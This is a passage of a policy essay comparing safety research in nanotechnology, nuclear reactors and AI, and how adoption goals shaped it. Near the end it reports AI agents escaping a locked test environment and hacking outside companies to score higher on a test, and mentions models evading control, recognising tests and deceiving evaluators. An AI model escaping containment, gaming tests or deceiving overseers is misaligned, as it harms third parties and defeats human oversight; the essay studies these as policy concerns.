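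Both counts can be right because they measure different things. The auditors asked whether a project's main purpose was to study risk. Maynard asked whether it would answer questions people already had, such as what makes a material harmful and how workers can use it safely. A study of how particles interact with cells might pass the auditors' test but get only a middling grade from Maynard's group. He accused the government of "wishful thinking" for treating general knowledge as a substitute for these answers. According to Mody, Maynard's group also found about $8 million of risk research that the government had failed to report, which would bring the group's total to about $21 million.

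The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the same federal strategy in a December 2008 report. Its committee focused more on planning than on totals, and concluded that the document lacked the essential elements of a strategy, such as clear goals, a plan for reaching them and a way to measure progress.

Funding did grow. A 2012 GAO follow-up found that reported EHS spending rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, and from 3 to about 5 percent of total nanotechnology spending. For 18 percent of the 2010 projects they reviewed, the auditors still could not tell whether the work was mainly about risk. Crudely taking 18 percent off the 2010 total leaves about $74 million, more than twice what the auditors had accepted for 2006. The criticism may have contributed to the increase, but so might the growing number of products on the market.

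In 2008 the chairman of the House science committee drafted a bill that would have reserved at least 10 percent of federal nanotechnology research money, or about $150 million a year, for EHS research. The House voted 407 to 6 for a bill to renew the 2003 act, but the Senate took no action on it, and Sargent describes two later attempts that also failed. EHS research therefore grew without a guaranteed share of funding. The reasons Sargent's briefing lists for the research include protecting the public and creating a regulatory climate that encourages investment.

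### Self-replicating machines

All of this research concerned materials that people were already making. The catastrophic risk was more speculative. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would assemble molecules into products with atomic precision. If machines that could copy themselves got out of control, they might consume the living world and turn it into "grey goo." The computer scientist Bill Joy revived the fear in *Wired* magazine in 2000, and Michael Crichton made it the subject of his 2002 novel *Prey*.

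Leading nanotechnologists dismissed the idea of grey goo. Colvin told Congress that *Prey* was science fiction, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003), and Williams said nobody "with half a brain" took grey goo seriously. Drexler, whose plan for molecular manufacturing was also unpopular, told Physics Today that "the mainstream has rejected the original goal" of nanotechnology because of "the quirks of politics," and that young researchers had heard that working on it would threaten their careers.

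He gave a fuller account in a 2004 essay, *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*. He argued that a vision of atomically precise machines had made the word "nanotechnology" famous, and that scientists from many other fields then adopted the word to attract money. According to the essay, the leaders of this coalition feared that public concern about dangerous machines would threaten their funding, so they tried to define nanotechnology in a way that excluded the machines. If this is true, the wish for public acceptance pushed a catastrophic risk off the research agenda.

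Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, argued that the machines were impossible. He wrote that an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once in a very small space to control a chemical reaction, and that its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Smalley replied that those machines work in water, which greatly limits what they can make. In their published exchange of December 2003, he also accused Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children."

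In the 2003 act, Congress ordered the National Research Council to make an independent study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used for manufacturing. The wording was odd, because chemists use "self-assembly" for the ordinary process in which molecules arrange themselves, and Drexler wanted machines to arrange them. But the act also ordered a study of responsible development that would cover self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. Research on societal concerns was to cover artificial intelligence too. According to SpaceNews, Representative Brad Sherman had successfully proposed that it include the possible development of non-human intelligence.

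The council's 2006 report sided with neither man. Its committee found that researchers could calculate in theory what molecular manufacturing might achieve, but could not yet reliably predict its speed, accuracy or efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could support such ideas with experiments. By then Drexler had become less worried about accidents. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need self-replicating machines that could get out of control, and that deliberate misuse was a more serious danger.

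Scientific judgement is probably enough to explain why agencies did not pay anyone to build assemblers. Reviewers often reject proposals that have no experimental support, whether or not the public finds them frightening, and Smalley had published detailed objections. But there was also real fear of alarming the public. Williams worried openly about a backlash, and Smalley complained about frightened children as well as raising chemical objections. Since the same people held both views, we can't tell from their statements which mattered more. Drexler said others had suppressed the idea of assemblers, though he had spent years promoting it.

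Doubts about feasibility are a weaker reason for refusing to study the danger. A funder who thought assemblers unlikely but not impossible might still have paid for a small, continuing effort to find out what they could do and watch for progress. The council found that nobody could predict how assemblers would perform, which suggests that such an effort would have been reasonable and that people who called assemblers impossible were too confident.

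Fear of alarm also encouraged some research. According to Mody, Congress included societal research in the 2003 act largely to help scientists answer Joy and Crichton. The same act ordered the council's study of self-replicating machines, so public anxiety probably helped get the catastrophic risk examined at least once, though many of the field's leaders would have preferred not to discuss it.

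## What happened to reactor safety research under an agency that promoted reactors?

By the mid-1960s, American companies were ordering large nuclear reactors, and engineers knew roughly how one could fail catastrophically. The government agency that promoted reactors also licensed them and ran the main research programme on how they might melt down.

Congress created this agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in 1946. A 1954 law required it to encourage private companies to use nuclear power and to protect the public from the hazards, as the historian J. Samuel Walker explains in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (2000). Separate staffs did the two jobs under the same commissioners. The Division of Reactor Development, on the promotional side, mainly designed new kinds of reactor, but it also ran the safety research and controlled the money for it. The regulatory staff,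 who needed the results to decide on licences, could only ask for experiments. The same was true of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who reviewed each proposed plant.

The AEC spent about $24 million on safety research in fiscal year 1963 and expected to spend $35.4 million in 1966. In 1965, after three advisory panels had asked for changes, it set up a steering committee to decide priorities. The committee's chairman, John Swartout, reported that the commissioners mainly wanted the research to prove reactors safe so that utilities could build them in cities. Officials from both staffs thought this goal was out of reach for the time being and a poor reason for doing research. Marvin Mann of the regulatory staff said that a programme to increase safety was worthwhile even if it wasn't guaranteed to achieve any particular goal. The committee met 14 times in four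 months and never settled its priorities.

### How a reactor melts

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core, and water flowing through the core carries the heat away. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 7 percent as much as before the shutdown. In a reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 210 megawatts. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, this remaining heat can melt the fuel.

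Emergency core cooling systems are meant to prevent this by spraying or flooding the core with more water. If they fail, the molten fuel may burn through the steel vessel that holds the core. The last barrier is the containment building, a shell of steel and concrete around the reactor.

### The accident study and its unpublished update

In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC what would happen if all these defences failed. Congress had wanted the study, known as WASH-740, for the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what companies would have to pay after an accident and committed the government to cover part of the damage. The worst case was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). Thomas Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over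 the AEC's regulatory work.

In 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, asked for an update. Some officials expected lower casualty estimates because newer plants had more safety equipment. But the plants were also much larger, and Brookhaven's scientists would not assume the equipment worked. One of their estimates reached 45,000 deaths.

The officials supervising the update worried about public acceptance from the start. At their first meeting, they agreed to avoid both excessive pessimism, which might turn people against nuclear energy, and anything that looked like a whitewash. Stanley Szawlewicz, who headed the safety research branch, later feared that opponents would quote the worst case and ignore how unlikely it was. But frightening figures were also useful for promoting reactors. Officials couldn't ask for a mild accident, because that would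 have weakened the case for renewing Price-Anderson.

They hoped that a low probability would soften the results. The Planning Research Corporation, a consulting firm, used 1,500 reactor-years of operation to estimate, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year. A record that short can't support a much lower figure. If the true chance were 1 in 500, the chance of completing 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. With 1,000 reactors, a rate of 1 in 500 would mean two catastrophes a year. Another method, which relied partly on judgement, gave odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

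Industry representatives urged the AEC not to publish. In June 1965, in a two-page letter to the Joint Committee, the AEC admitted that the damage could be substantially greater than the 1957 figures, but it gave no numbers. Commissioner John Palfrey, who had argued for publication, later told an opponent of nuclear power that no new report existed. The AEC released the drafts in 1973, when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue. They contained little that reactor engineers didn't already know, so the secrecy probably harmed the public debate more than it harmed the science.

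### From surviving a meltdown to preventing one

In 1966 the advisory committee was reviewing two large plants, Dresden III in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York, when it realized that a molten core of that size might break through the containment building as well as the reactor vessel. This became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the fuel was heading for China. The committee's chairman, David Okrent, later wrote a history of the period, *On the History of the Evolution of Light Water Reactor Safety* (1978). Wellock quotes him calling the discovery a "revolution" in the safety of light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled type.

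The committee drafted a strongly worded letter asking the AEC for better emergency cooling, and for research and new designs that would let a plant withstand a meltdown if the cooling failed. The commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter, saying the public might misunderstand it. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, also feared it would hurt the industry and offered a task force instead. The committee agreed, over the protests of some members, and approved both plants with improved cooling.

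William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory led the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded, and Ergen warned that the group might be too optimistic. Its report of October 1967 was the first official public admission that containment might fail after a loss of cooling water. The group expressed confidence in existing emergency cooling systems but called for more research on them and on the behaviour of molten fuel. The advisory committee had most wanted work on designs that could survive a meltdown, but the group recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on these. The AEC published the report with a press release that left out its findings.

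The AEC's largest safety experiment changed in the same direction. Researchers had planned to cut off cooling water to the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho, until its core melted. In 1967 the AEC decided to use the reactor to test emergency cooling instead.

| When planners made the estimate | Main experiment | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | Let the core melt | Winter 1968 |
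| July 1965 | Let the core melt | April 1969 |
| 1967 | Test emergency cooling with nuclear fuel | 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Test emergency cooling with nuclear fuel | Late 1974 |

The first such test with nuclear fuel took place in December 1978. The change of plan alone had nearly stopped construction for two years. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, had also managed the project badly, and the AEC had insisted on building the test reactor to the strict quality standards it wanted for commercial plants.

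Annual spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while utilities were ordering more and larger plants. Presidents Johnson and Nixon were cutting budgets, but Milton Shaw, who ran the division that held the safety money, also gave priority to the fast breeder, a planned reactor that would make more fuel than it used. Safety research on breeders received $5.2 million in 1969 and $7 million in 1970. Shaw and his staff ignored the regulatory staff's requests for a study of designs that could survive a meltdown.

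The money moved from studying what happens after a meltdown to preventing one, and from the reactors that companies were ordering to the one the AEC hoped to develop next. This differs somewhat from the shift towards everyday faults that a simple theory of drift predicts, since a broken main pipe is itself a rare and dangerous event.

### The cooling tests and the hearings

The AEC relied heavily on emergency cooling but still had little evidence of how well it worked. In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho tested it four times on a small model whose electrically heated core was nine inches long instead of the usual 144. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The crude model had only one loop of piping, while commercial reactors had two to four, which gave the water other ways to reach the core. But nobody knew for certain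 whether the same thing would happen in a real plant.

The AEC tried to keep the results inside the agency until it had worked out what they meant. Stephen Hanauer, who led the internal review, learned that money was also running out. Eight of the twelve people working on supporting tests for LOFT were due to lose their jobs, and workers had already taken the model apart to build a better one. The story reached the front page of the *Washington Post* in May 1971. Seaborg then asked the president's budget office for emergency research money and got $2 million. A senior AEC manager told Congress that the programme needed another $30 million or $40 million.

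In June the AEC issued interim rules without waiting for Hanauer's group to finish. The rules required the metal tubes around the fuel to stay at or below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit after a loss of cooling water. The commissioners wanted to reassure the public and the boards that granted licences, and to avoid delaying more than fifty applications. Some of the AEC's own scientists doubted the rules, as did the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. Public hearings ran on and off from January 1972 to July 1973, and Wellock reports that opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it. At the end of 1973 the AEC lowered the limit to 2,200 degrees. By then its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had taken light-water reactor safety research away from Shaw's division.

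### Was promotion to blame?

Many engineers sincerely believed that the best way to deal with a meltdown was to prevent it. Nobody had a proven way to hold a molten core. Westinghouse offered to put a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel at Indian Point II, but did not rely on it. The advisory committee, the strongest advocate of research on meltdowns, kept approving plants. The engineers were largely right about the equipment, because the emergency cooling worked better in the LOFT tests than the computer models had predicted.

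But some of their confidence went beyond the evidence. Wellock quotes the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, as arguing that extreme accidents needed no research because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur." Ergen and a minority of his task force thought many of its conclusions rested more on judgement than on established fact, and considered writing a dissent.

Licensing gave officials another reason to prefer research on prevention. A regulator with dozens of applications to decide can immediately use the results of an emergency cooling test, whereas research on molten fuel might show that every plant needed a feature nobody knew how to build. Licensing also made spending on safety research harder to justify. The Bureau of the Budget asked why the AEC wanted more money for it while licensing large numbers of reactors it had judged safe.

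According to the law-journal article *Innovation & Atomic Energy*, the government also withdrew from research and development on light-water reactors after it "declared victory" in 1963, when a utility ordered a reactor without a subsidy. Safety spending kept rising until about 1966 and the AEC later asked for more than it got, so the budget doesn't fit very well with the idea that safety work shrank as part of this withdrawal.

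Engineering judgement probably explains most of the choice to concentrate on prevention. The agency's role in promoting reactors better explains the secrecy, since people who are convinced that a plant is safe have no need to deny that a study exists. It also helps to explain why research on ordinary reactors had to give way to the breeder. These decisions are less clearly linked to the justification of safety research as an aid to adoption. The commissioners did value safety research as a way of getting reactors into cities, but that goal should have favoured research on meltdowns, because a reactor that could survive one would have been much easier to put near people. They neglected this research anyway, partly because they did not think it urgent.

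### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC later funded the most thorough study of reactor catastrophes yet attempted, again because it wanted public acceptance. In 1971 it refused to give Senator Mike Gravel the unpublished update but promised him a new one. It planned to use a few staff members and about $200,000, but the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) eventually employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, and Saul Levine of the AEC managed it day to day.

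Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts with a system failure and traces the combinations of broken parts or human mistakes that could have caused it. With a failure rate for each part, the team could calculate the chance of each path to a meltdown.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and either of two pumps can save the core. If each pump fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years. But if a fire in shared wiring also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000, and the core melts once in roughly 900,000 years. An analyst who overlooks the wiring underestimates the risk of a meltdown by a factor of 11.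 According to the NRC's timeline of its history, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 started a fire that burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

Wellock uses a notebook kept by Tom Murley, an AEC official who worked with Rasmussen, to show how far the study was meant to reassure. The AEC's general manager hoped it would "bury WASH-740." Commissioner James Ramey added the comparisons with everyday dangers, and for months he resisted letting Rasmussen estimate the consequences of accidents. "If it shows just one human life, I'm against it," he joked. The commissioners gave full approval in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects at one in a million. He had done little of the fault-tree work by then. In September he told Congress that he expected the results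 to be "fairly favorable."

Levine and Hanauer instead wanted the study to help regulators find the weak points in a plant, and it did. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly 60 times the figure that experts had been repeating for years. It found that the main causes were small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems at once, while officials had focused mostly on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The study also found that most meltdowns would do much less harm than WASH-740 had suggested.

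The summary gave the public a more comforting message. For example, it rated 100 reactors about as likely as falling meteorites to cause an accident that kills 1,000 people. That comparison counted early deaths but left out cancers that would appear years later. The summary also compared well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with calculated risks that had a large margin of error.

After complaints in Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But it found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it called the summary a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the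 overall risk estimate reliable.

An agency that wanted good publicity had therefore paid for research on catastrophe, and some of the findings were unwelcome. But it had agreed to pay because it expected to like the answer, and the NRC disowned the summary, which was the part written to reassure.

### After the split

The AEC did not last long enough to benefit. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed a law that split it into two agencies, which opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development and about 6,300 employees, and the NRC took over regulation and about 2,000. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) attributes the wider change in regulation to new civic groups and ambitious politicians, who broke up an alliance of utilities, the AEC and the Joint Committee. Worry about safety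 was only part of the reason for the split, because Congress also wanted a single agency for energy research.

The NRC's independence has become an issue again. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) reports that the federal government has directed the NRC to overhaul its rules and license reactors faster, and warns against losing public confidence in the NRC's oversight.

The 1974 law gave the NRC its own research office, so people with no reactors to promote now controlled a safety budget. Most of the laboratories and test reactors stayed with the other agency, and the NRC had to pay to use them. The change in who controlled the money did not by itself change the research agenda. For its first four years, the NRC still concentrated its research on large pipe breaks and emergency cooling. It had practical reasons to continue, because LOFT was half-built and the 1973 rules needed supporting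 data.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments and turned it down. About half the core melted. The vessel and the containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

A small leak made worse by human error was the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had warned about. General Electric had also argued in the 1960s that the AEC, by focusing on a few large accidents, could miss small mishaps that led to serious ones. The industry's complaint that the research was unrealistic therefore had some merit, although the companies were asking for less research on meltdowns at the time.

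Research on what happens after cooling fails became a major programme only after Three Mile Island. The NRC and foreign partners paid for experiments that overheated reactor fuel until it broke apart, and for studies of how molten fuel erodes concrete and how hydrogen burns inside a containment building. An international group of sponsors let part of the fuel melt in LOFT's last experiment, in July 1985, more than twenty years after the AEC had first planned to do so.

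## How is AI safety research now defended as a route to adoption?

The Atomic Energy Commission hoped that safety research would get reactors into cities, and it neglected research on how to survive a meltdown. Advocates of AI safety research now also promise governments that it will bring the technology into wider use, but some of them want the money to go to research on severe and remote dangers.

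### A memo to Washington

Jam Kraprayoon defended AI safety research as a route to adoption in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (2025). He wrote the memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, while he was a fellow in a programme on AI safety policy. He starts from a poll in which 32 percent of Americans said they trusted AI, and predicts that low trust will slow uses of AI that could help the economy and national competitiveness.

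Most of the research he then asks for has little to do with everyday complaints. He wants scientists to find out how AI systems acquire abilities that nobody predicted, and to test whether the systems can deceive people or help make weapons. He also wants better protection against theft of AI models, and research on whether large numbers of AI agents could coordinate without humans noticing or let one failure set off others.

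Kraprayoon expects companies to deal with chatbots that give bad customer service and driverless cars that crash, because customers demand it and companies fear liability. He wants the government to fund research on problems that offer no quick commercial return to whoever solves them.

One reason companies don't pay for the research themselves, even if distrust costs them sales, is that each company bears only part of the cost of a scandal. Suppose an accident with one company's agents would cost the whole industry $100 billion in lost sales, and a $300 million research programme would lower the chance of it by one percentage point. The programme is worth $1 billion to the industry but only $200 million to a company with a fifth of the market, so no such company would pay for it alone. A government that cared only about adoption would still have a good reason to fund it.

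Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could begin by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to security and to assurance, the work of establishing that a system performs as intended. This resembles the genome project's set-aside, except that agencies could start or stop it without a new law. The money would come from AI research in general, so the shift need not reduce what agencies already spend on catastrophic risk. He thinks the full plan needs dedicated funding from Congress, including about $40 million a year for a fellowship and the small grants its fellows would manage.

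The memo's weak point is what it offers companies. Outside researchers can't study the most advanced models unless companies let them, so Kraprayoon proposes a consortium in which companies would lend models and computing power. In return, they would get commercial rights to the results and government-funded researchers "working on their deployment challenges." A company would presumably rather help a team fixing its customers' problems than one looking for evidence that its model deceives people. The consortium could therefore end up doing the work Kraprayoon wanted to leave to the market. But two government agencies would lead it, and they could insist that it study the harder questions.

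### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has brought AI scientists together twice, in April 2025 and May 2026, to encourage public and private investment in safety research. The second meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, in which Casper and colleagues write that a trusted AI ecosystem will help people "embrace AI with confidence" and leave the most room for innovation "while avoiding backlash." They also argue that rivals share an interest in safety, and compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information.

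Casper and colleagues' research priorities cover seven policy areas, but they name AI adoption as what is at stake in only one, AI agents in the economy. In biology, they warn that a major AI-assisted attack may be possible within months or years. They want researchers to measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, find ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download, and improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

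Their priorities on loss of control also go well beyond reliability. They call for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for ways to check whether AI systems that supervise other AI systems can be trusted. They also want developers and governments to define red lines for abilities that would let a system undermine human control. Customers would notice little benefit from this work in the near term.

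The new edition differs from the 2025 one in ways that serve both adoption and the prevention of catastrophe. Casper and colleagues added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, largely because businesses want to use agents but doubt their reliability and security. Its topics include limiting agents to the access they need and making sure people can interrupt them. Casper and colleagues also put models that resist oversight among the most urgent subjects for research, and made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a separate fourth part of the agenda because incidents were increasing despite efforts to prevent them.

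A growing interest in adoption therefore did not push catastrophic risk off this agenda. But adding a subject to a list of priorities requires no funding, and the list does not rank the seven areas. A ministry with enough money for two could choose agents and consumer protection, and truthfully say it was following the scientists' advice.

### America's safety institute changes its name

Official language changed faster in the United States. President Biden's administration created an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025),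 he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

The centre remained responsible for testing advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies. Its new instructions were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks," such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden malicious behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries. These are serious dangers, but loss of control is not among the examples. The word "demonstrable" also makes it harder to include, since researchers often study a future danger because nobody can demonstrate it yet.

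Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed what he called the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition.

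The centre's later work gives some support to both. NIST's March overview (2026) lists tests of whether models could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, tests of whether attackers could hijack AI agents, and quick evaluations of Chinese models. The centre was therefore still testing for severe misuse after it was renamed. But none of the listed work is mainly about whether an American model might pursue aims of its own, so Carvao's worry about long-term risk was reasonable.

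NIST also renamed the consortium of outside organisations that had worked with the institute, and now wants it to focus on "AI innovation and adoption." FedScoop called the change part of a trend away from safety, but also reported that the consortium's six working groups would include one on risks and impacts and another on chemical and biological security. The change looks more like relabelling than a new agenda, although it is hard to tell from the working groups' names what their members will do.

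The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name reflects President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" as a term for AI of any kind, not a new interest in machines that surpass humans. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that diplomats must now use the term even in emails and official titles.

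Money and independence probably matter more to the centre than its name. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform. Its staff have also begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money. NIST still publishes some of the centre's other work, including a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out attacks.

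Members of Congress who want a stronger centre have also cited competition. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, presents publication as a way to keep America's "competitive edge." In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and Budd are both Republicans.

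### AI Forge

The administration that dropped "safety" from the institute's name also started a research programme on some of the central problems of alignment. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 pointed out that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommended research so that the country could use AI more fully in these settings. This reasoning fits the adoption justification, with the government itself as the customer.

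The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the military, and the National Science Foundation launched the resulting programme in June 2026, with the testing centre as a partner. The programme is to pay university teams to work on interpretability (understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions), control (making it do what its operators intend) and robustness against deliberate attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* page presents the hypothesis behind the programme, which is that such research "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies."

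Applicants also get a guide, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), with 15 research challenges. Five concern enemies who tamper with training data or manipulate an AI agent. Several of the others resemble alignment research. One is to build secure enclosures for AI agents, on the assumption that an agent's learned goals may differ from what its operator wants. Another is to develop tests that a model cannot cheat by recognising them as tests, that probe for deception, and that estimate the risk of "rare but catastrophic failures" as well as average performance. Rabanser and colleagues noted that an average can hide such failures. The guide also describes the work on control as preparation for keeping more capable future systems under human control.

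Like Kraprayoon, DARPA argues that these problems need public money because companies see no immediate profit in them. The programme also resembles his memo, which proposed, about six weeks before the Action Plan appeared, a consortium of universities, AI companies and government led jointly by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The resemblance doesn't prove that he had any influence, since DARPA's own scientists may have wanted such a programme anyway.

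This argument for safety research includes catastrophic risk partly because of who the customer is. Someone who uses AI to write emails loses little if it fails badly once in a million times. An armed force that lets AI take part in life-and-death decisions could lose a great deal, so it has a reason to pay for research on rare failures before adopting the technology. Its concern may still be narrower than the public's, because it worries most about the systems it uses itself.

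The programme's purpose also rules out some questions. In a challenge on systems that keep learning during use, DARPA states that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make such systems secure. An applicant who suspects that the military should not use them at all would have to seek funding elsewhere. The genome project's ethics programme had a similar limit. Two of the challenges on control also require that safeguards not degrade mission performance. That is sensible if researchers can find such safeguards, but the safest design might be slower.

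Nobody can judge the portfolio yet. Some time after the launch, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. A later description, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, adds assurance as a fourth field and includes the question of how people can keep effective authority over agents as AI grows more capable, so the subject is still on the agenda. The call also appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. That could matter because Myers found that scientists mostly apply for grants close to their existing work.

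The people who choose the projects may have different goals. Erwin Gianchandani of the National Science Foundation said in an agency statement that the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities." A panel that pursued that goal could prefer proposals that make AI more useful to soldiers over proposals that explain how AI might escape their control.

### Why argue from adoption?

AI Forge is the best American evidence that the adoption argument works as a political tactic. Lutnick regarded earlier standards as an excuse for regulation, and an official who agrees with him may distrust any programme justified by existential risk but can still support research that lets the army and industry use AI with confidence. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group ARI, accordingly praised the plan's call for research on interpretability and control as a way to reduce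 risks and keep America's lead.

Advocates also hope the argument will bring in more money, because governments that want to use AI in their armies, hospitals and offices may spend far more on making it usable than on a small office that studies its dangers. The evidence for this is still thin. The only figure for AI Forge's grants, $750,000 to $3 million each, comes from *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), published on a website for grant-seekers. Ten grants at the top of that range would total $30 million, three times the testing centre's annual funding.

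Defending safety research as a route to adoption is risky, because officials can hold researchers to that promise. A team that found a danger but no remedy would have failed by that standard and might lose its next grant.

The promise also depends on people believing that fear is slowing AI adoption. Casper and colleagues call uncertainty about safety a barrier to adoption, but they also report that revenues from the most advanced models grew by more than 400 percent in a year. A finance minister who reads both might ask how much the research could increase adoption. The case for funding the research to prevent harm, by contrast, gets stronger as AI spreads, because more can go wrong.

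### The case for saying it openly

The tactic made most sense when officials would not listen to talk of catastrophe, but they have become more willing to listen. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode had forced the company to pause training its models. He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

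A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They said their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

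The letter's signatories earn their living from selling AI, yet they wanted the means to slow it down, and their letter did not promise faster adoption. People outside the industry should therefore not need more permission to discuss the danger plainly.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves very fast while political institutions barely move. But when AI companies endorse a call for government action, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the letter, a sceptic may suspect the companies of wanting rules that suit them.

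The suspicion deserves some weight, because a rich company can afford compulsory safety tests more easily than a small rival can. However, limits on the most advanced AI would first restrict the companies that build it, and whether the danger is real doesn't depend on their commercial interests.

Advocates would still face such suspicions if they talked about adoption instead. Kraprayoon's plan would give companies publicly funded researchers and the commercial rights to what those researchers discover, which a critic could fairly call a subsidy.

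Open argument has so far affected debate more than research. In September, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor them, though the president has also asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. Neither step funds research on loss of control, which AI Forge has invited universities to study despite its emphasis on adoption.

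## Did the adoption argument change what Britain's Alignment Project funded?

Britain's Alignment Project is further along than AI Forge. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the project's first 60 grants, and ministers presented them as a way to get more people to use AI. AISI had published its research questions in summer 2025, so we can compare the ministers' reason for the grants with those questions and, to some extent, with the work the grants fund.

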